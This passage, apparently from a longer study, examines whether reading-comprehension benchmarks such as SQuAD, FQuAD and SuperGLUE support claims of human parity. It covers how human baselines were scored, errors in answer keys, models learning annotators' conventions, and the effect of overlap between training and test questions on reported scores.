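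Whether a vote is the right human standard depends partly on the system. A group vote is a natural counterpart to an ensemble, which also pools several sets of answers, while one person's answer is a natural counterpart to a single model. In January 2018, Microsoft and Alibaba compared ensembles with single human answers. The human score on SQuAD 2.0 used a form of pooling, so the ensemble that passed it in March 2019 was a fairer match in this respect. But a score from a vote should not be described as the performance of "a human", since no individual achieved it.

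### The missing reference answer

SQuAD 1.1's scoring method also gives systems an advantage. Stanford removes a worker's answer from the key before scoring that answer, because otherwise every worker would match their own answer, but it scores systems against the full key. If there are three reference answers, a person has two chances to match and a system has three.

Suppose three workers highlight "monsoon trough", "the monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough". The scoring program deletes "the", so the first two answers become identical and the third becomes "movement of monsoon trough". If the third answer is used as the human response, it matches neither of the others, so its exact match (EM) score is 0. Its precision is ½ and its recall is 1, so its F1 is 0.67. A system that gives the same response gets an EM of 1, because the answer key it is scored against includes the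 third answer.

| Who responds "movement of the monsoon trough" | Reference answers | EM | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The crowdworker | The other two | 0 | 0.67 |
| A system | All three | 1 | 1 |

A simple model shows how much this can matter over many questions. Let *q<sub>i</sub>* be the share of people who choose phrasing *i*, and let *k* be the number of reference answers. Someone who chooses phrasings in the same proportions as everyone else will match at least one reference answer with probability:

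$$P_k = \sum_i q_i\left[1-(1-q_i)^k\right]$$

In an invented example, each question's answer has two acceptable phrasings, and 80% of people choose the same one. A crowdworker scored against two reference answers matches at least one of them 84.0% of the time. A system that perfectly imitates people's mix of phrasings is scored against three and matches 89.1% of the time, so it beats the human baseline by about five points without reading any better. If it learns always to use the more popular phrasing, it matches 99.2% of the time. Both the extra reference answer and the chance to learn the more popular phrasing were available to systems trained on SQuAD.

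The first advantage alone could have produced the lead that Microsoft announced in January 2018. The crowdworkers missed 1,687 test questions, so on each one the second worker's answer differed from all the other reference answers. Whenever Microsoft's system gave the same answer as the second worker, it was marked right even though the worker had been marked wrong. Only Stanford could count these cases, but if there were 33, about 2% of the missed questions, then removing the second worker's answer from the key for both sides would have erased the system's lead.

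d'Hoffschmidt and colleagues reduced one part of the problem in FQuAD, which has three answers to each development and test question. They treated each of the three answers in turn as the human response, scored it against the other two, and averaged the results. In the monsoon example, the three rounds give EM scores of 1, 1 and 0, for an average of 0.67, and an average F1 of 0.89. The human score no longer depends on which worker happened to come second.

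Even with rotation, systems still have an extra chance to match, because d'Hoffschmidt and colleagues compared them with all three answers. Scoring systems against the same pairs of answers as the humans would remove this advantage. A system that responded "movement of the monsoon trough" would then also average 0.67 EM and 0.89 F1.

FQuAD's results show the same split between measures as SQuAD's. On the test set of version 1.1, people scored 75.9 EM and 91.2 F1. The smaller version of CamemBERT, a French language model, scored higher than people on EM (78.4) but lower on F1 (88.4). The larger version scored higher on both, with 82.1 EM and 92.2 F1.

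The large model's advantage on the development set depends on the type of question:

| Question type | People, EM | CamemBERT (large), EM |
|---|---|---|
| Where | 66.5 | 74.3 |
| How many | 82.1 | 87.8 |
| When | 78.3 | 83.3 |
| Who | 90.5 | 87.7 |

The French engineering students probably lost points on dates and places because such answers have several acceptable forms, not because they had trouble finding them in a Wikipedia paragraph. d'Hoffschmidt and colleagues give the example of the date of Napoleon's coronation, where "mai 1804", "en mai 1804" and "1804" are all acceptable. Names usually leave less room for choice, and people outscored the model on "who" questions. The model could learn the usual form of an answer from more than 50,000 training examples.

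Answer length has a similar effect. With articles removed, FQuAD's answers average 4.24 words and SQuAD's 2.72. D'Hoffschmidt and colleagues found that human EM falls quickly as answers get longer, while F1 changes much less. They think the longer answers partly explain why people score about six points lower in EM on FQuAD than on SQuAD, despite nearly identical F1 scores.

They also suggest that SQuAD 1.1 has more reference answers, an average of 4.8 per question, but Rajpurkar and colleagues give that number for the answers they collected to measure human accuracy on SQuAD 2.0.

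### The mixed baselines of SuperGLUE

SuperGLUE combines ten language-understanding tasks, several of them reading-comprehension tests, into one overall score. Declerck and colleagues audited its human baselines and found that the methods varied from task to task. The table shows five of the tasks, each with the highest score among the top five systems in the overall ranking at the time.

| Task | Questions people answered | How answers were combined | Hourly pay | People | Best system |
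|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ: yes-or-no questions about a passage | 100, or 3% of the test | Vote of five | $23.75 | 89.0 | 92.4 |
| MultiRC: questions that need several sentences | All 166 test items | Vote of four | Not stated | 81.8 | 89.6 |
| ReCoRD: reading with common-sense knowledge | Not stated | Not stated | $3.60 | 91.7 | 96.4 |
| RTE: whether one text implies another | 500 of 3,000 | Vote of five | $17 | 93.6 | 96.0 |
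| WiC: whether a word has the same sense twice | 300 of 1,400 | Average of individuals | Not stated | 80.0 | 77.7 |

Systems answered the full test for every task, but the human baselines for BoolQ and five other tasks come from random samples of 100 questions each. Random sampling doesn't bias the human score, but a sample this small makes it imprecise. On BoolQ, the best system leads by 3.4 points and the standard error of the human score is about 3.1, so the system may be no better than the people were.

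The people tested also differed between tasks. For BoolQ and the other five tasks with 100-question samples, SuperGLUE gave crowdworkers a short training phase and admitted only those who scored at or above the median. For RTE, workers had to get 65% of 20 practice questions right. Both rules are reasonable ways to exclude people who misunderstood the task, but the median rule also removes many of the weaker performers. The BoolQ figure is thus the result of a vote among selected workers, while the WiC figure is an average of individual scores. SuperGLUE's overall human score combines the two even though they measure different things.

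Declerck and colleagues suspect that low pay lowered human scores, especially on ReCoRD, where workers earned $3.60 an hour. This is plausible, but the audit did not compare people doing the same task for different wages. Systems also led on BoolQ, the best-paid task in the table, so low pay cannot be the whole explanation. On WiC, people outscored systems even without a vote to combine their answers.

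The audit gives good reasons to distrust the human scores, several of which probably understate what people can do. It does not establish what people would score under better conditions. Declerck and colleagues find no real evidence that the systems are superhuman, but they acknowledge that without properly designed experiments, nobody can claim that people are still better either.

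## Answer-key errors and annotators' habits

A fine-tuned system can gain marks by learning the habits of the annotators who wrote the answer key, even if it reads no better than people do. It can learn which of several good answers they usually prefer, how they settled unclear questions, and which mistakes they tended to make.

On SQuAD, most human mismatches came from optional words, and human scores by answer type fit this pattern. Rajpurkar and colleagues report that crowdworkers scored 95.4 F1 on people's names and 93.9 on dates, which have fairly obvious boundaries, but only 82.4 on verb phrases.

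The first system that Rajpurkar and colleagues built also had trouble finding the exact span. It chose the right sentence 79.3% of the time but matched a reference answer exactly on only about 40% of questions. Some of this gap came from misreading, since a sentence can contain two names or two dates. The rest came from answers that began or ended in a different place from the reference answers, and a system can learn these boundaries from examples. But learning the usual length of an answer helped this system little. Without information about length, its F1 fell only from 51.0 to 50.5, though other features, such as the grammatical form of the span, probably supplied some of the same information.

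### Unclear questions and wrong answers

Rajpurkar and colleagues found that 6.1% of their 192 hand-labelled questions either had no unique answer or had a key answer they disagreed with. One question asks for "the main goal" of criminal punishment, but the passage describes crime control only as "a major goal". Trischler and colleagues put 5.4% of their 1,000 SQuAD questions in a similar category. On these questions their own model beat the four human readers, although it trailed them by 12.2 points F1 overall. We would expect this if the model had learned the annotators' preferences, because closer reading cannot settle a question the passage leaves open. But the result covers only about 54 questions, and Trischler and colleagues did not investigate the cause.

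Even a small advantage of this kind could have decided the January 2018 comparison. If 5.4% of SQuAD's test questions are ambiguous, that is about 515 questions. Microsoft's ensemble led the crowdworkers by 33 questions. If the two were level on all the other questions, matching the key on 6.4% more of the ambiguous ones than the crowdworkers did would account for the whole lead.

Other answers in the key are wrong. Declerck and colleagues found a passage in BoolQ, SuperGLUE's yes-or-no reading task, that describes shower gel as "an effective and perfectly acceptable substitute to shampoo". The question is whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel, and the key's answer is yes, so a careful reader who answers no is marked wrong.

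In MultiRC, another SuperGLUE task, readers judge each suggested answer separately as true or false. For a question about what changes an object's motion, the answer key marks "Mass of the object" as true and "The object's mass" as false, so anyone who treats the two phrases alike will get one of them wrong.

Declerck and colleagues picked these examples from tasks with suspiciously low human scores, so their list does not give an error rate. Some of their complaints are also debatable. For example, they object to answering "no" when asked whether you can have your phone in prison, because the passage mentions a ban in "most prisons". Many people would think "no" was the better answer, and people who correct a key bring their own conventions to it.

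They also gave 25 people at a language-technology conference six items from WiC, the task of deciding whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. The majority agreed with the answer key on only three. Yet people outscored the best systems on WiC. Doubtful labels favour a system only if they follow a pattern it can learn.

### The ceiling that a faulty key sets

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and 5% of the answers in its key are wrong. A perfect reader matches the key on the other 950 questions and scores 95%. A system can score higher only by giving some of the same wrong answers as the annotators.

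Let *w* be the share of the key that is wrong, *s* the share of sound questions that a reader gets right, and *e* the share of wrong answers that the reader reproduces. Then:

$$\text{score} = 100\,[(1-w)s + we]$$

| Reader, with 5% of the key wrong | *s* | *e* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect reader | 100% | 0% | 95.0 |
| Model that misreads a little | 97% | 0% | 92.2 |
| The same model, predicting most of the errors | 97% | 80% | 96.2 |
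| Perfect reader who also predicts every error | 100% | 100% | 100.0 |

The model in the third row gets about 28 sound questions wrong and still scores more than a point higher than the perfect reader. A model that predicted every error in the answer key could get one in 19 sound questions wrong and still tie with the perfect reader.

This depends on how predictable the errors are. If an annotator clicked the wrong button at random, there is no pattern to learn and *e* stays low. Ambiguous questions lower a good reader's score less than wrong answers in the key do. Someone who chooses at random between two acceptable answers will match the key half the time, so if 6% of a test's questions are ambiguous in this way, that reader loses about three points.

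CommitmentBank, a SuperGLUE task about whether a statement follows from a text, has a more learnable pattern. Declerck and colleagues noticed that the key usually marks a statement as false if it comes after words such as "don't think" in the text. If a speaker doesn't think "they" should abolish something, for example, the key marks "they should abolish it" as false. Declerck and colleagues object that doubting a statement does not make it false. The key's answer is reasonable if the question is what the speaker believes, but a person who takes the stricter view loses the mark every time. A system can learn the rule from examples without any reasoning about which view is right.

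Systems have exceeded such a ceiling on RVL-CDIP, a benchmark for sorting scanned documents. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, reviewed all 400,000 documents and judged about 10.5% of the labels to be wrong. If the test set has the same error rate, a perfect classifier would score about 89.5%, but the best published score is 98.8%. Near-duplicate pages in the training and test sets probably helped. The original release also had no definitions of its categories, so Larson and Leach wrote their own. The error rates they found range from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters, and some of the "errors" may be labels that consistently follow a different definition of a letter.

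### Learning the annotators

In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) tested whether models learn the habits of individual annotators. They fine-tuned BERT on three benchmarks that record who wrote each item: OpenBookQA (science questions), CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) and MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another).

Telling BERT who had written each item, which should not help it answer, raised its accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI. The rise on CommonsenseQA, from 53.6% to 55.3%, could have been due to chance. BERT could also often identify the writer from the text alone. Its F1 was between 0.76 and 0.91 for the five most prolific CommonsenseQA writers, but stayed below 0.5 on MNLI.

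Geva and colleagues then tested BERT on examples from annotators whose work it had not seen in training. On OpenBookQA, its accuracy on five groups of new annotators was 12 to 23 points lower than on random samples of the same size. On the other two benchmarks, its accuracy on new annotators was sometimes lower and sometimes higher.

To test whether some annotators just write harder questions, the researchers moved 10% to 30% of a prolific annotator's items into the training set, removing other items to keep its size constant. If the items were simply hard, accuracy on the annotator's remaining items should have changed little. It rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA but barely changed on MNLI.

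These experiments are good evidence that models can learn annotators' habits, but the effect varies too much to assume it is the same size in SQuAD. One person wrote 24% of the OpenBookQA items used in the experiment, and OpenBookQA's annotators also wrote the wrong options, which may contain clues that a span-based test such as SQuAD lacks. The effect could still occur in SQuAD, because the same pool of workers wrote its training and test questions. Geva and colleagues recommend using different annotators for training and test sets.

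Another indication comes from comparing scores on clear questions with scores on the whole test. In *Human vs. Muppet*, Nangia and Bowman (2019) measured people on GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE. After brief instructions and 20 examples per task, people averaged 87.1, while the best system at the time scored 83.9. According to Declerck and colleagues, the human lead grew by more than three points when Nangia and Bowman kept only the questions that all five annotators agreed on.

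Some of that increase is automatic, because removing questions people disagree on also removes many human mistakes. But on some tasks the systems scored lower on the remaining questions than on the full test. If the disputed questions were just difficult, removing them should have raised the systems' scores. Declerck and colleagues infer that the systems had learned quirks shared by the training and test sets.

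Larger language models show a similar effect. *Sanitized open-source datasets for natural language and code understanding*, by the AI company Imbue, compares a 70-billion-parameter model that Imbue fine-tuned with commercial models that it did not. Imbue's model beat OpenAI's GPT-4o by the widest margins on tests with subjective boundaries, such as whether an action is ethically acceptable. On the ethics test, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro judged about 65% of scenarios unethical, compared with 43% in the answer key, and this difference accounted for almost all its errors. Imbue attributes its model's lead to learning the boundaries during fine-tuning. This explanation is more believable because it makes Imbue's model look less impressive.

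### Scores on corrected keys

In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) rechecked samples from fifteen older benchmarks. Three were reading tests, including HotpotQA, which requires readers to combine passages, and DROP, which often requires them to count or put events in order. The researchers gave the questions to several language models and inspected by hand each one that at least one model missed. They then corrected wrong answers, added other acceptable answers, and removed questions that were too unclear to mark.

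| Benchmark (250 questions each) | Removed | Wrong answer in the key | Share with either fault | Share of model errors due to the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 86 | 4 | 36.0% | 82% |
| HotpotQA | 66 | 6 | 28.8% | 91% |
| DROP | 41 | 6 | 18.8% | 77% |

The 36% rate for SQuAD 2.0 should not be applied to version 1.1. It is about six times the earlier estimates for the original SQuAD, partly because version 2.0 added unanswerable questions. One of them is "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?", which a crowdworker seems to have made by changing "is" to "isn't".

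The models averaged 56.2 errors on 250 original SQuAD 2.0 questions (22.5%) and 9.9 errors on the 164 questions left after cleaning (6.0%). The remaining errors were real failures, and every model made some. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed three questions, while OpenAI's o3-mini missed 35.

The ensemble that passed the human baseline in March 2019 missed only 12.9% of the original test under strict exact match. The models of January 2025 had a higher average error rate, even though they were far more capable in general and Vendrow and colleagues had GPT-4o accept equivalent wordings. The comparison is rough because the samples differ and the average includes some small models. But the older ensemble had been fine-tuned on SQuAD's own questions, an advantage the newer models lacked in this test. It could have learned, for instance, that oddly negated questions are usually unanswerable.

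Vendrow and colleagues' method cannot find a faulty question on which every model agrees with the key. Their error counts are therefore minimums, and the cleaned test may still give models credit for some wrong answers. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) shows how much such credit can matter in image recognition. With corrected labels, 26% of the best model's errors turned out to be right, but 13% of its successes turned out to be wrong, because the original labels had named things that were not in the pictures. Accuracy therefore rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%. On a broader set of images, accuracy rose from 62.5% to 70.5%, but there the researchers added acceptable labels and kept the original ones, which can only raise a score.

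Corrections have made larger differences on other benchmarks. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) reports that about 42.5% of 275 items from FOLIO, a logic benchmark, had annotation errors, and that language models scored 11 to 23 points higher after correction. *Hard or Mislabeled?* found that corrections changed rankings less than they changed accuracy. But in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026), a study of systems that turn questions into database queries, rankings before and after correction were only weakly correlated.

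A claim of human parity depends on the gap between human and system scores, and correcting the answer key should raise human scores too. Vendrow and colleagues did not test people on the cleaned questions, so we cannot tell from their results whether the human baseline on SQuAD 2.0 would rise by more or less than the models' scores.

### When a convention is part of the task

One reply is that learning a convention is a legitimate part of the task. A system that learns to leave out optional words is following SQuAD's instruction to choose the shortest span, and an employer who wants dates in a particular format would rightly prefer a system that had learned that format. Declerck and colleagues distinguish keys that record annotators' differing views from keys that enforce one view set out in guidelines. The reply is strongest where there are guidelines, because anyone can read the rule. It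 does not apply to the shower-gel question, since nobody would want a system to learn that answer.

The reply fully holds for a test-set claim, since it doesn't matter whether a system got its marks by reading, learning conventions or reproducing errors. It also holds for a population claim if the new items come from the same annotators or follow the same written rules. With new annotators, a system's advantage may disappear, as the drops on OpenBookQA show.

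The reply fails when the claim is about ability. Someone who writes "in 1996" where the annotators wrote "1996" has understood the passage just as well, and other annotators might have preferred the longer answer.

If conventions are part of the task, people need a chance to learn them too. *SuperGLUE* (2019) gave crowdworkers some chance to do this by having them check their answers to 30 practice examples per task against the key before the real test.

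## Measuring overlap between test questions and training questions

A benchmark's training and test questions can share more than annotators' habits. Sometimes the test repeats a training question in slightly different words, and a system that has memorized the answer can answer correctly without working it out. To judge a claim of human parity, we therefore need to know how much of the test resembles the training set and how well the system does on the rest.

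### Kinds of similarity

The table lists kinds of similarity from closest to loosest. The last column shows how splitting SQuAD by article, as Rajpurkar and colleagues did, affects each kind.

| What the training and test items share | Example | After SQuAD's split by article |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | The same question about the same passage | Excluded |
| The question, reworded | "who plays max voice in a goofy movie" and "who does max voice in a goofy movie" | Rare (about 1.0% of questions) |
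| The answer | Two unrelated questions answered "David Bowie" | Remains (24.0% of questions) |
| The document | Different questions about one article | Excluded |
| The source and question writers | Questions by the same crowdworkers about different Wikipedia articles | Remains throughout |

Some questions still recur because two articles can mention the same person or event and prompt the same question. The percentages come from *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?* (Wang, Liu and Zhang, 2021), which used the public development set.

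Even a 1% overlap could matter when a lead is small. If 1% of the test set's 9,533 questions also repeat training questions, that is about 95 repeats. Crowdworkers matched the answer key on 82.3% of all test questions. If they did equally well on the repeats, a system that got every repeat right would gain about 17 questions over them, which is about half of Microsoft's 33-question lead in January 2018. Repeats could explain only a small part of the 489-question lead that Google's BERT ensemble had that October.

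Scores can fall sharply when no document appears in both the training and test sets. Elangovan, He and Verspoor (2021), in *Memorization vs. Generalization*, studied AIMed, a dataset for finding interactions between proteins. A sentence that names three proteins produces several items, one for each pair, and a random split can put some in the training set and others in the test set. When the researchers split the data by document instead, the F1 scores of three systems fell by between 13 and 14 points.

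A search for identical items can miss most of the overlap between training and test sets. In *conditional semantic textual similarity*, systems rate how similar two sentences are with respect to a stated condition. *Annotating Training Data for Conditional Semantic Textual Similarity Measurement* (2025) reports that only two complete items appeared in both the training and test sets of its benchmark, but 27% of the test sentences and 41% of the conditions appeared in both.

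Splitting SQuAD's questions by article cannot remove the similarity that comes from shared writers and instructions. On OpenBookQA, Geva and colleagues found that shared writers can raise scores. Instructions can have a similar effect, because question writers copy patterns from the examples they are shown. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (2022) tested this on Quoref, a reading benchmark about which person or thing a phrase refers to. A fine-tuned model scored 86.7 on test questions that followed such a pattern and 73.1 on the others. On DROP, scores were lower on the patterned questions (76) than on the rest (78.9), so a familiar pattern does not guarantee a higher score.

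### How to measure overlap

Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, measured overlap in three tests of factual knowledge: Natural Questions and WebQuestions, which both come from search engines, and TriviaQA, which comes from trivia websites. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Match the answers. Clean up the reference answers as SQuAD's scoring program does, then check whether each test answer also occurs as a training answer.
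2. Retrieve similar training questions. For each of 1,000 randomly chosen test questions, list up to 50 training questions whose answer is the same, contains the test answer or is contained in it. If there are more than 50, keep those that share the most words with the test question.
3. Ask people to judge. Three experts read the lists and marked any training question that was a paraphrase of the test question and had the same answer.
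4. Divide the test into classes. A question belongs to the first class if the training set contains a paraphrase of it, to the second if only its answer recurs, and to the third if its answer is new.
5. Score each system separately on each class.

Two people who judged the same 100 questions agreed on 93% of them. They were sometimes generous about what counted as a match. For example, they paired "where was bin laden found and killed?" with a training question that asked for the country, because the answer key lists Abbottabad, a city, as the answer to both.

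Automatic methods make worse mistakes. Elangovan and colleagues compared each test item with its nearest training item by counting the words they shared, ignoring very common ones such as "not". By this measure, the film review "good movie" is identical to "it's still not a good movie". They acknowledge this problem but consider the method good enough to find simple leaks.

The first row below is from step 1 and the second from step 3. The SQuAD column gives Wang and colleagues' results from nearly the same procedure.

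| | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer also in training | 63.6% | 71.7% | 57.9% | 24.0% |
| Question paraphrased in training | 32.5% | 33.6% | 27.5% | 1.0% |

A search for exact duplicates would have found none in the three tests that Lewis and colleagues examined, because the repeated questions are all paraphrased. But in a sample of 100 paraphrased pairs, 81 differed by only a word or two, 14 took some skill to recognise as paraphrases, and 5 took more. TriviaQA's answer overlap is high partly because its answer key accepts an average of 13.7 names for each answer, compared with 1.2 in Natural Questions.

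### Scores by class

Lewis and colleagues scored three types of system. Open-book systems (RAG, DPR and FID) look up Wikipedia passages before answering. Closed-book systems (T5-11B and BART) rely on what they retained from training. The two nearest-neighbour systems find the most similar training question and copy its answer. One compares words, giving rare ones more weight, and the other compares numerical representations of the questions' meaning. All scores are exact match (EM).

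| Test and system | Whole test | Question repeated | Only answer repeated | Answer new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Natural Questions** | | | | |
| RAG | 44.5 | 70.7 | 34.9 | 24.8 |
| DPR | 41.3 | 69.4 | 34.6 | 19.3 |
| FID | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| T5-11B | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Nearest neighbour (meaning) | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |
| Nearest neighbour (words) | 22.2 | 56.8 | 4.1 | 0.0 |
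| **TriviaQA** | | | | |
| RAG | 56.8 | 82.7 | 54.7 | 29.2 |
| DPR | 57.9 | 80.4 | 59.6 | 31.6 |
| FID | 67.6 | 87.5 | 66.9 | 42.8 |
| BART | 26.7 | 67.3 | 16.3 | 0.8 |
| Nearest neighbour (meaning) | 28.9 | 81.5 | 11.2 | 0.0 |
| Nearest neighbour (words) | 23.5 | 68.8 | 5.1 | 0.0 |
| **WebQuestions** | | | | |
| RAG | 45.5 | 81.0 | 45.8 | 21.1 |
| DPR | 42.4 | 74.1 | 39.8 | 22.2 |
| T5-11B | 44.7 | 82.1 | 44.5 | 22.0 |
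| BART | 27.4 | 71.5 | 20.7 | 1.6 |
| Nearest neighbour (meaning) | 26.4 | 78.8 | 17.1 | 0.0 |
| Nearest neighbour (words) | 19.4 | 63.9 | 8.7 | 0.0 |

Every system did much better on test questions that repeated training questions. On WebQuestions, BART scored 71.5% on repeated questions but only 1.6% on questions whose answers did not appear in the training data. On Natural Questions and TriviaQA, it scored slightly lower overall than a nearest-neighbour system that can only copy training answers. Such a system is a useful baseline because its score shows how many test questions can be answered correctly by copying.

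The open-book systems could do more than copy training answers. FID correctly answered 34.5% of the Natural Questions items whose answers did not appear in the training set, well below its overall score of 51.4%. Roughly 364 of the 1,000 labelled questions were of this kind, so the standard error on the 34.5% is about 2.5 points.

Memorization may not explain the whole drop in scores, because questions with new answers could also be harder. Lewis and colleagues point out that common answers, such as countries and famous people, usually appear in the training set. The new answers are therefore more obscure on average.

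In *Challenges in Generalization in Open Domain Question Answering*, Liu, Lewis and colleagues (2021) divided the difficult test questions into those that name something absent from the training questions and those that combine familiar elements in a new way. As an example of the second group, the training set might include a question about when the next episode of one series is coming out, and the test set might include the same question about another series that appears elsewhere in training.

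On Natural Questions, BART scored 76.3% on repeated questions, 5.9% on new combinations and 3.4% on new names. FID scored 78.9%, 40.0% and 47.7%. The scores on repeated questions differ from those in the table because Liu and colleagues defined repetition by the parts of the question. When they replaced unfamiliar names with familiar ones in both questions and passages, the open-book systems' scores hardly changed, so unfamiliar names were not the main difficulty. T5-11B often relied on what it had learned in fine-tuning. On new combinations, 63.2% of its answers also appeared in the training set.

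### Overlap when the test supplies a passage

These figures do not transfer to SQuAD, because systems taking the three tests get no passage and must recall answers from training, while a SQuAD system can find the answer in the passage. SQuAD also has far fewer repeated questions. When Wang and colleagues removed the passages and fine-tuned BART on SQuAD's questions and answers, it got only 1.5% right, compared with 30.0% on WebQuestions.

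Question similarity can still raise scores on passage-based tests. emrQA is a benchmark of questions about patients' medical records, generated from templates such as "What is the current dose of" followed by the name of a drug. *Clinical Reading Comprehension* (Yue, Jimenez Gutierrez and Sun, 2020) found that the best system had F1 scores of about 70 and 95 on two parts of emrQA, close to the 75 and 95 that medical experts scored on small samples. But its performance dropped by 40% on new questions that experts wrote about records from another source.

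Rawat, Weng and colleagues (2020), in *Entity-Enriched Neural Models for Clinical Question Answering*, isolated the effect of question overlap. They used the same test questions and kept the test patients' records out of training, but varied whether the training set included the templates behind the test questions. A version of BERT adapted to clinical text scored 82.3 F1 with those templates in the training set and 74.8 without them.

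Leaving out the templates also made the training set about a third smaller. The smaller size probably mattered little, because Yue and colleagues found that another system did about as well with 5% to 20% of emrQA's training questions as with all of them. The drop of 7.6 points is good evidence that familiar wording helped, even though every question came with the sentence containing its answer. SQuAD's crowdworkers wrote questions without templates, so the effect there could be much smaller.

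### ELI5, where most questions recur

ELI5 consists of questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", which call for paragraph-length answers. Its creators tried to remove repeated questions by comparing the words they contained. Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, checked how well this had worked. They took 300 questions from the validation (development) set, retrieved the seven most similar training questions for each, and had three crowdworkers rate every pair.

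Of 300 validation questions, at least 81% had a paraphrase in the training set, and all had a training question on a similar topic. The raters' agreement was only fair, so the researchers also checked the labels by hand. An automatic paraphrase detector flagged 46% of the questions, which means it missed more than two-fifths of the paraphrased questions.

Krishna and colleagues' system scored no better on repeated questions than on the other 53, with 24.3 against 24.8. But these are ROUGE-L scores, and ROUGE-L, which scores answers by the word sequences they share with a reference answer, is too crude to show whether repetition helped. Copying the question five times scored 20.0 on the validation set, higher than two published systems. The researchers' system also outscored answers written by people, 24.4 to 21.2, although human judges preferred the people's answers by 68% to 14%. We should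 check that the measure separates good answers from bad ones before concluding from equal scores that repetition makes no difference.

Deleting the repeated questions would leave about 290 of the 1,507 validation questions. Krishna and colleagues instead recommend dividing the whole collection again, perhaps by reserving an entire topic, such as sport, for evaluation.

### How random splits inflate scores

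The three tests with no passages were all split at random by question. If people often ask the same thing, a random split will put some versions of a question in the training set and others in the test set.

*We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues, 2020) compared random splits with new samples on seven language tasks. The new samples were texts that a user would expect the system to handle, such as headlines from the same sources a year later. Systems performed better on the random split than on the new samples in all seven tasks.

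The scores here are the share of a random guesser's errors that a system avoids. When BERT had to detect whether someone had swapped two neighbouring words in a sentence, it scored 80.8% on the random split but only 45.0% on sentences from new books. If guessing is right half the time, those scores correspond to accuracies of about 90% and 73%. For sorting news headlines by topic, the drop was much smaller, from 68.1% to 61.8%.

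The researchers also split the existing data to make the training and test sets as different as possible, but in four of the seven tasks, results were still better on these test sets than on the new samples. Rearranging existing data therefore cannot replace collecting new data. Repetition doesn't explain all of the decline on the new samples, because some of it comes from changes in source or date.

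Removing overlapping questions sometimes leaves the ranking of systems unchanged. *FlexiSLM* (2026), a study of models that answer spoken questions, removed test questions that also occurred in its training data. Most systems' overall scores fell, but their order stayed the same. In contrast, Søgaard and colleagues found that one component of a part-of-speech tagger improved its results on random splits but worsened them on new text. Even a stable ranking of systems is not enough to support a claim of human parity, because people's scores may not fall by the same amount when the repeated questions are removed.

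### How equal totals can hide different results

The overall score is an average of the class scores, weighted by the size of each class. If class *c* makes up a share *w<sub>c</sub>* of the test and a system scores *s<sub>c</sub>* on it, then:

$$S = \sum_c w_c s_c, \qquad \sum_c w_c = 1$$

On Natural Questions, 32.5% of the questions are repeated, another 31.1% repeat only an answer, and 36.4% have new answers. For BART this gives:

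$$0.325 \times 67.6 + 0.311 \times 10.2 + 0.364 \times 0.8 \approx 25.4$$

The result of 25.4 is slightly below BART's actual score of 26.5 because the experts labelled only a sample of the questions. Repeated questions contribute 22.0 of those 25.4 points, or 86%. For FID, they contribute 46%.

In an invented example, two systems take a reading test on which 30% of the questions are repeated, 30% repeat only an answer and 40% have new answers:

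| | Question repeated | Only answer repeated | Answer new | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 98 | 90 | 74 | 86 |
| System B | 86 | 86 | 86 | 86 |

If the human baseline is 85, developers can claim human parity for both systems. On a test where every question had a new answer, A would score 74 and B would still score 86, assuming the questions were equally hard. A leaderboard that lists only total scores doesn't show this difference.

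### What similarity means for a human-parity claim

Overlap does not affect a test-set claim, which covers only the questions in the test.

A population claim assumes that new questions will resemble the old ones, because both are supposed to come from the same process. Natural Questions consists of real searches, and people will keep asking who played a part in a film. A system that remembers the answers would do well on those searches, and penalising it for that would be odd. Elangovan and colleagues similarly argue that memorising is not necessarily a disadvantage if the training data are large and varied enough.

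This defence works only if new items repeat the training data as often as the test items do. In AIMed, the random split created much of the overlap by putting items from the same document in both the training and test sets, so results on that split provide little evidence of performance on new documents. To support a claim about new Wikipedia articles, the test set must be split by article, as SQuAD's is. Some repeated questions are acceptable if the claim is about future searches.

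When test questions overlap with training questions, a high score may come from recalling answers or recognising familiar patterns rather than from understanding the text. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) explain in their textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* how a model can do well on a test drawn from the same distribution as its training data by using cues that happen to accompany the right answer. A model that identifies cars by the road behind them will succeed as long as the test photographs also show cars on roads.

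Overlap between test and training questions does not by itself refute a claim of human-level performance, because the system might have answered the repeated questions correctly without having seen them before. Changing the training data and measuring the effect provides stronger evidence. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports that training on reworded test items raised accuracy on MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning about stories, by up to 22 points, while a comparison benchmark did not improve. The same kind of overlap can arise in pretraining, where it is harder to trace.

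People usually gain less from overlap than systems do because they have not studied the training set. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Tedeschi et al., 2023) notes that systems can exploit accidental correlations between training and test items that people cannot find. Even the researchers who practised for SQuAD saw only a tiny share of its training questions. People have some advantages too. For example, a keen quiz player may already have seen many of the questions in TriviaQA.

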